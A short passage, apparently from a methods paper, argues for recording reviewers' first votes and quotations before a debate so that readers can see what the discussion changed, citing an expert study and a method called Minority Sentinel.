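Recording first votes also lets readers see what the discussion changed. Cecil and Freedman recorded the experts' verdicts before and after the experts read the complaints, and 20% of the judgements became findings of error only afterwards. Minority Sentinel also uses the models' first answers to count how many changed during the debate. If the reviewers already vote separately before the debate, recording a verdict and a quotation from each requires little more than storage.
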